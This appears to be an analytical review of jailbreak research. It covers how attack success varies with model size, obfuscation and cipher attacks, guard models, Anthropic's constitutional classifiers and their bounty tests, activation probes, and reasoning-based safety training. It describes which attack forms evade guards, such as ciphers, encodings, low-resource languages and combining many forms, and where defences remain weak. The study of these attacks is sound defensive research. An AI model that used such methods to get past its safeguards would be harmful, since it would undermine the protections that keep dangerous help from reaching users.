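*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. Here are the results for the two families that Pal tested at several sizes.

| Model | Plain | In a template | Increase (percentage points) | Log-odds shift |
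|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 |

Attack success fell steeply with model size in both families. The templates raised the log-odds of success by a fairly similar amount across all twelve models, between 1.7 and 2.9, although in percentage points their effect seems to have been much larger on the small models.

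If a template raises the log-odds of an answer by 2.3, it multiplies the odds by about 10. A model that answers 30% of plain requests has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The template raises these to 4.3, which is a rate of 4.3 / 5.3, or 81%. A model that answers 3% has odds of 0.031, which rise to 0.31, a rate of about 24%. The template multiplies both models' odds equally, but it appears to affect the first model more if we compare percentage points (a rise of 51 against 21) and the second more if we compare ratios (8 times higher against 2.7).

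On this scale, the large models did better under attack mainly because they started from a lower rate. The templates were not clearly less effective against them, and there is no sign that greater capability made the templates more effective.

The shifts for the large models are uncertain because some of them answered only about seven of the 400 plain requests, so a few mistakes by the automated judge could change the figures considerably. The average shift was 2.3 for the six small models and 2.0 for the six large ones. Pal calculates that both averages would be about 2.6 if the judge had missed 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones. Pal assumed these error rates and did not measure the judge's actual ones.

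The finding that attacks succeed less often on larger models is better supported. Up to 31% of a small model's replies were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, and the judge may have counted some of these as harmful. Even after Pal subtracted all such replies from the success rates, most of the small models averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones.

Two models did not fit the size trend. Attacks on Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, succeeded 25% of the time, less than half the rate for Llama 3.2 3B. Attacks on Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, succeeded 41% of the time. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token and was the oldest model in the study, so either its design or its age could explain the result.

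### Seven small models and obfuscated text

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak, but the trend was not statistically significant (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). A ρ of −1 would mean that every larger model was safer than every smaller one. With only seven models, ρ has to reach about −0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a fairly strong effect of size.

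The researchers used 50 prompts of each of five kinds: direct requests, role play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override instructions, and obfuscation. The obfuscation prompts mixed encodings and ciphers with altered spelling and other languages. They worked on every model, with success rates between 56% and 72%.

The correlation with size is about −0.19 for obfuscation alone but still −0.64 for the other four kinds together. One would expect this if larger models refused more reliably but also understood more of the disguised requests. The evidence is weak, because the seven obfuscation rates were close together and the judge was lenient.

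The overall obfuscation rate of 62.3% includes replies with heavy caveats or incomplete detail. The judge rated only 7.1% of the replies fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated the judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports far lower success rates for encodings on two of the same models. Base64 and ROT13 attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 64% and 56% for obfuscation in Niloy and Rahaman's tests. Some of the gap may come from their inclusion of altered spelling, which takes little decoding, and some from differences between the judges.

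How replies are judged can greatly affect the results, even for a single encoding. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports a 1.5% success rate for Base64 on Qwen2.5-14B. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* used different requests and reports that 20.9% of the same model's Base64 replies scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

Niloy and Rahaman found that a second judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, counted some refusals as successes. It put the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B at 40.8%, compared with 18.4% from the main judge. At least 49 of its 102 supposed successes were refusals with curly apostrophes, which the software did not recognise.

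### A wider attack surface with a lower success rate

A more capable model can be safer on plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to some encoded or enciphered ones. In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of plain harmful requests, compared with 67% for Mistral-7B. Under two of the encodings and ciphers they tested, however, GPT-4o fulfilled 42% and 46% of the requests, while Mistral-7B fulfilled almost none.

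The mix of requests determines which model has the higher average. If 95 of every 100 harmful requests were plain and five used those two disguises, GPT-4o would answer about 31 and Mistral about 64. If half were disguised, GPT-4o would answer about 37 and Mistral about 34. Panfilov et al. and Pal mainly tested jailbreaks in readable language, so a new weakness to ciphers would barely change their averages.

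Trying a request in several forms can also make up for a lower success rate in each. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests in each of 12 forms, and the chances are independent, trying all 12 gets an answer to 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of requests. That is slightly more than the 20% answered by a model that can read only one form and answers 20% of requests in it. In practice, a model that refuses a request in one form may tend to refuse it in others too, which would make the combined rate lower.

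A model that becomes able to read a cipher will not necessarily remain vulnerable to it. GPT-5 could read many ciphers that older models could not, and it gave few or no harmful answers in them. But when refusal fails, a stronger model may give a more useful answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax (the loss of answer quality caused by a jailbreak) from complex ciphers shrinks as capability rises.

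### Size, capability and safety training

Model size is a rough measure of capability, because a recent small model can outperform an older large one. Test scores measure capability more closely, but models with high scores also tend to be newer and may have had better safety training. Panfilov and colleagues could not adjust for this because developers rarely disclose how much safety training their models receive.

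Pal's small models also ran locally in compressed form, while the large ones ran on commercial services that may have had their own filters. The settings for generating text varied too. Pal cites earlier studies with conflicting results, including one that found no effect of size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another, an automatically optimised attack was more successful on larger models, with a success rate of about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

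Chance differences between training runs add further uncertainty. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 data mixtures, then made two versions of each model with the same safety training, for 150 models in total. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the examples in safety training for 19%. So about half of the variation was between models with the same size, data mixture and safety training.

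Chance had an even stronger effect on which jailbreaks worked. Two copies of one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. For separate runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81. The most effective of 91 templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another run only 27% of the time. Most comparisons test one model at each size, so a small set of jailbreaks can make one size look worse by luck. The fall from 71% to 13% in Qwen2.5 is unlikely to be luck alone, but a difference of a few percentage points could be.

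A better test of capability would use several pretraining runs at each size and give every model the same safety training. It would measure decoding rates and refusals of matched harmless requests as well as attack success. Chang and colleagues standardised the safety training and also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but models that small probably can't read most ciphers. Repeating the experiment with models large enough to read them would cost far more, because researchers would have to pretrain each one several times.

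## Tests of defences that must also read the disguised text

Most of the success rates so far come from models tested on their own, but developers also place guard models around them. If Wei and colleagues are right about safety-capability parity, a guard as capable as the main model should handle disguised requests much better than a weaker one.

### A guard as capable as the main model

In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested guard models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main model, using codes they had invented. One guard checked each request and another checked each answer. Both were ordinary chat models prompted to flag unsafe content, and both saw the whole conversation, including the lesson that taught Sonnet the code. The researchers tried three models as guards and also sent 100 clearly harmless requests in code.

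| Guard | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku allowed by far the fewest harmful answers of any guard, but it blocked almost everything, including harmless requests. GPT-4o mini blocked about 12% of the harmful requests that had succeeded without a guard and 12% of the harmless ones, so there is little sign that it could tell them apart.

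The Sonnet guard blocked no harmless requests, so it was not blocking requests just because they were encoded. It was the same model as the main one, so it could presumably read the codes equally well. Yet it stopped only about one in seven of the requests that had succeeded, and it tripled the number of calls to Sonnet. Huang and colleagues had expected a guard as capable as the main model to help more.

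The scoring makes the guards look somewhat worse than they were. An attack counted as a success if any of six codes got through, so a guard had to stop every attempt that would have worked. If three attempts would have worked and a guard has a 50% chance of catching each, it stops all three only 12.5% of the time. The Sonnet guard may therefore have caught a fair share of individual attempts.

Even so, the ability to read a code was not enough. Sonnet may have learned to recognise harm mostly in plain text, in which case a second copy would share the first one's weakness. Computational overload could also have affected both copies. Or the guard may have failed because nobody had trained it for the job. Parity concerns how sophisticated the safety mechanism is, and a capable model with a short prompt may not be a sophisticated mechanism.

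### Guards that cannot read the text

Many guards are much smaller than the models they protect. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which have 8 and 7 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests in each of 19 encodings and ciphers. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 requests in any genuine cipher. Chat models related to the two guards could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 forms at all, respectively, so the guards probably could not read many of these requests. A guard this weak would add almost nothing to the refusals of a model like GPT-5, which can read many ciphers.

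The guards also passed some requests as safe even though their activations showed signs of harm. In one encoding that leaves the visible text unchanged, Llama Guard blocked 83 of the 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked 71. A probe of their activations found signs of harm in about 8 of the requests that Llama Guard let through and 7 of those that WildGuard let through. Better decoding would not fix these failures, because the guards already had the information. WildGuard's block rate may partly reflect over-blocking, since it also blocked 45 of 100 harmless requests in plain text.

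An ordinary program can decode a public encoding before the guard reads the text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that its small, fast classifier caught all 100 harmful Base64 prompts in a test when a program decoded them first, and only 7% without that step. This is a large gain for very little computation, but the result covers only harmful prompts and an encoding that the designers had planned for.

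*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. The proof uses cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computation to solve. The filter runs too briefly to solve the puzzles that the model can solve, so it cannot distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one. The theorem concerns the worst possible prompts and does not predict how often a fast filter will fail on common ciphers.

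### Guards and low-resource languages

A guard can also lose accuracy when the user writes in another language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The proposed action stayed in its original form, so this test is easier than recognising a harmful request in Amharic.

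Every significant increase in missed attacks was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B had the largest drop, catching 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic. Some mid-sized guards with at least 12 billion parameters instead blocked up to 5 percentage points more harmless actions. Greater capability seems to have helped guards keep recognising attacks, as the argument for parity predicts.

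The strongest commercial guards' verdicts barely changed across languages, but the evidence is limited. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test Claude Sonnet 5 in Swahili or Amharic. They tested Gemini 3.8 Flash in both, and it gave identical verdicts in every language. However, it also gave the same verdicts when they withheld the request, so its consistency does not show that it understood Amharic.

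Four guards that developers trained specifically to judge agents were the most sensitive to language. After subtracting changes caused by trivial differences in spacing, translation into Swahili or Amharic changed about 6% of their verdicts, compared with about 3% for five small general-purpose models. The benchmarks used to train such guards are in English, so mismatched generalization may affect guards as well as the models they protect. Not all the changes were for the worse, since one of the four, ShieldAgent, blocked fewer harmless actions after translation.

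### Training guards on disguised examples

Anthropic tried to close this gap by including disguised text in a guard's training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For example, it permits explanations of household chemicals but forbids help acquiring restricted ones. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers that cover each category.

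The researchers next translate these examples, paraphrase them, apply known jailbreaks to them and combine these methods. The meaning stays the same, so a harmless question remains a harmless example after translation. This should teach the guard to respond to the content of a request rather than its form. Another model generates further attacks, and a large collection of ordinary harmless text helps limit over-refusal.

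The system has one guard for inputs and another for outputs. The output guard rescores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through. The researchers also train the input guard to block attempts to set up coded communication, so it can stop an enciphered request it cannot decode.

In the first version, both the guards and the main model were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,700 hours of attempts, no submitted method had got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants tried encodings, but the most successful reports relied mainly on other methods.

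This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public service. Sharma and colleagues then trained guards based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet from requests about chemical weapons. They tested the system on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods missing from the guards' training data. The guards cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The guards also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

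The test set comes close to measuring how often a model complies with prompts it has decoded, because the researchers kept only prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a model without safety training. This removes most prompts that were too garbled to understand. Their wider collection of attacks included ciphers and translations, but the success rate combines all the methods in the test, so a weakness to ciphers might not show in it.

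These results also help explain why Huang and colleagues' Sonnet guard did so poorly. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained Haiku guards with versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had only been given instructions, sometimes with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The Haiku guards stopped more attacks than any of these and added fewer refusals, so training made up for their smaller size.

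Among guards based on five sizes of Claude 3 model and trained the same way, the larger ones still caught more attacks, which supports the argument for parity. Training on more kinds of transformation also generally helped, as one would expect if guards fail because their training covers too few kinds.

### Judging an answer together with the request

The original output guard saw only the answer, and some answers are unclear without the request. "Use the second one" could refer to a paint colour or a dangerous chemical. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output guards with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then keeps checking the answer in light of that request while the model writes. They found that their usual input guard could do this without special training.

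Anthropic again paid people to attack the system. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight test questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. For the first comparison, they set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. The table also includes two later versions.

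| System | Main model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
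| Probe plus exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate, but two vulnerabilities are too few to rule out luck. If it were as easy to attack as the older system, a result at least this good would occur about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. A gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about one time in 20. The comparison is rough because the systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between tests.

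Attackers also needed more time to defeat the exchange classifier. Four methods got answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. These tests may understate what skilled attackers can do. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked across the questions on the two-stage version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

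The exchange classifier was based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and protected Opus 4, a much more capable model. It evidently didn't need to match Opus 4's general ability to be useful. Judging whether an answer contains dangerous chemistry may require less skill than writing the answer, especially when the classifier can check for harm throughout the reply.

The attack counts again combine many methods, so they don't show how the system handles ciphers in particular. Cunningham and colleagues note that a guard can often interpret Base64 in an answer without seeing the request. For such encodings, judging the request and answer together may be little better than judging the answer alone.

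### A probe that uses the main model's own reading

The last version begins with a linear probe, which checks the main model's activations for signs of harm as the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already calculated those activations. When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the conversation to a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the guard's score with the probe's. In a month of traffic, the system sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard.

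A probe does not need to decode the text itself, because it can use whatever the main model has decoded. The probe in He and colleagues' study worked this way once their model had learned to read ciphers. Using a probe also avoids the situation in the impossibility theorem, where a filter has to interpret a prompt with much less computation than the model.

The probe can still fail if the model's signal for harm is weak, as Frank found with a cipher and Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages. A probe can benefit from a more capable model's better understanding of disguised text, but the probe's developer still has to set a threshold that works across different kinds of text.

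Probes and separate guards make different mistakes. On Anthropic's collection of past attacks, combining a probe with the Haiku 4.5 guard worked better than combining two separate guards. The probe alone flagged more harmless science questions, so adding the guard as a second check helps limit over-refusal.

### Wider safety training for the main model

A developer can also train the main model to refuse in more languages and encodings. Deng and colleagues reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe answers this way, and LASA extended some of the benefit to Swahili without Swahili training data. But three open models became less safe when Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained them to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

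Wang and colleagues concluded from a domain-adaptation analysis that training on refusals alone may teach a model to rely on superficial features of a request. They then trained the model to reason about the safety of each request, using examples written with the help of safety guidelines. The model became significantly better at resisting kinds of attack that were not in its training.

OpenAI had developed a related method, deliberative alignment, for its o-series reasoning models in 2024. The developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. They give it the relevant safety policy along with each prompt, collect its reasoning and answers, and keep the good examples. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on these examples, so it has to learn the policy and how to apply it. Finally, another model that can see the policy scores the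 answers, and the developers use the scores as rewards in further training.

Written reasoning could help with encoded requests by letting the model decode the text before judging it. OpenAI reported that the method generalised well to unfamiliar safety tests, and that o1 resisted more jailbreaks while refusing fewer harmless requests. But its announcement's only example of encoded text is the ROT13 one. The gap between GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b in Handa and colleagues' tests also suggests that reasoning alone is not enough.

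### Does reasoning change the decision?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) suggests that reasoning often has little effect on whether a model refuses. The study tested gpt-oss-20b and three other open reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A probe trained on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether it would answer or refuse with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95, so the decision was usually set before the model wrote any visible reasoning.

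To see whether later reasoning could change the outcome, the researchers stopped it at different points and generated eight final replies from each. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of replies that refused. This is 1 when half the replies refuse and 0 when all or none do. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2. A split of 95% to 5% would give 0.19.

Turning reasoning on left the usual decision to answer or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model both refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones. Extra safety training had similar limits. ThinkSafe, one such method, reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 87% to 31%, but raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 6% to 45%, so the model became more cautious without becoming much better at telling the two apart.

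This result may not apply to a cipher that the model has to work through letter by letter. If the model decided at the first token, before decoding anything, it would have to rely on something other than meaning, such as the request's appearance, and would treat harmful and harmless requests in the cipher alike. GPT-5 treated them differently in Handa and colleagues' tests, so it probably decided after decoding at least part of the text. A model that reads Base64 fluently could decide much earlier, and reasoning might then add little.

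Wang, Tang and colleagues are more optimistic about reasoning. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, they say that written safety reasoning significantly improves resistance to jailbreaks, but warn that it can also expose harmful information, a problem that Handa and colleagues saw in gpt-oss-20b. Wang and Tang's team want to get the same benefit without having the model write out its reasoning. That may be harder for encoded requests, because the model may need to write down the decoded text of a difficult cipher before it can judge the request.

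### How much parity does a defence need?

Wei and colleagues were right that a defence can fail because it cannot read disguised text that the main model can read. But matching the main model's general ability is not enough, and it is not always necessary. An untrained copy of Sonnet missed most successful attacks on Sonnet, while trained guards based on Haiku gave useful protection to stronger models. A defence that judges meaning mainly needs access to the decoded text, or to the main model's understanding of it, and training in how to use that information.

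The case is weaker for ciphers than Anthropic's overall results might suggest. Its guards learn to block coded communication as such, so they may stop many enciphered requests because of their form. The refusal rate in ordinary traffic would barely show this. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a cipher and a guard blocked all of them, the overall rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points. Anthropic's filters have paused at least one chat about a harmless Caesar cipher, so people with legitimate reasons to use ciphers could be refused much more often than the average implies. Measuring the guards' harm gap on enciphered requests would settle the question.

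Anthropic's strongest results also cover only a few kinds of dangerous knowledge, mostly about weapons. If someone asks in cipher for help with fraud, there may be no comparable defence, and the outcome then depends mainly on whether the model itself refuses.
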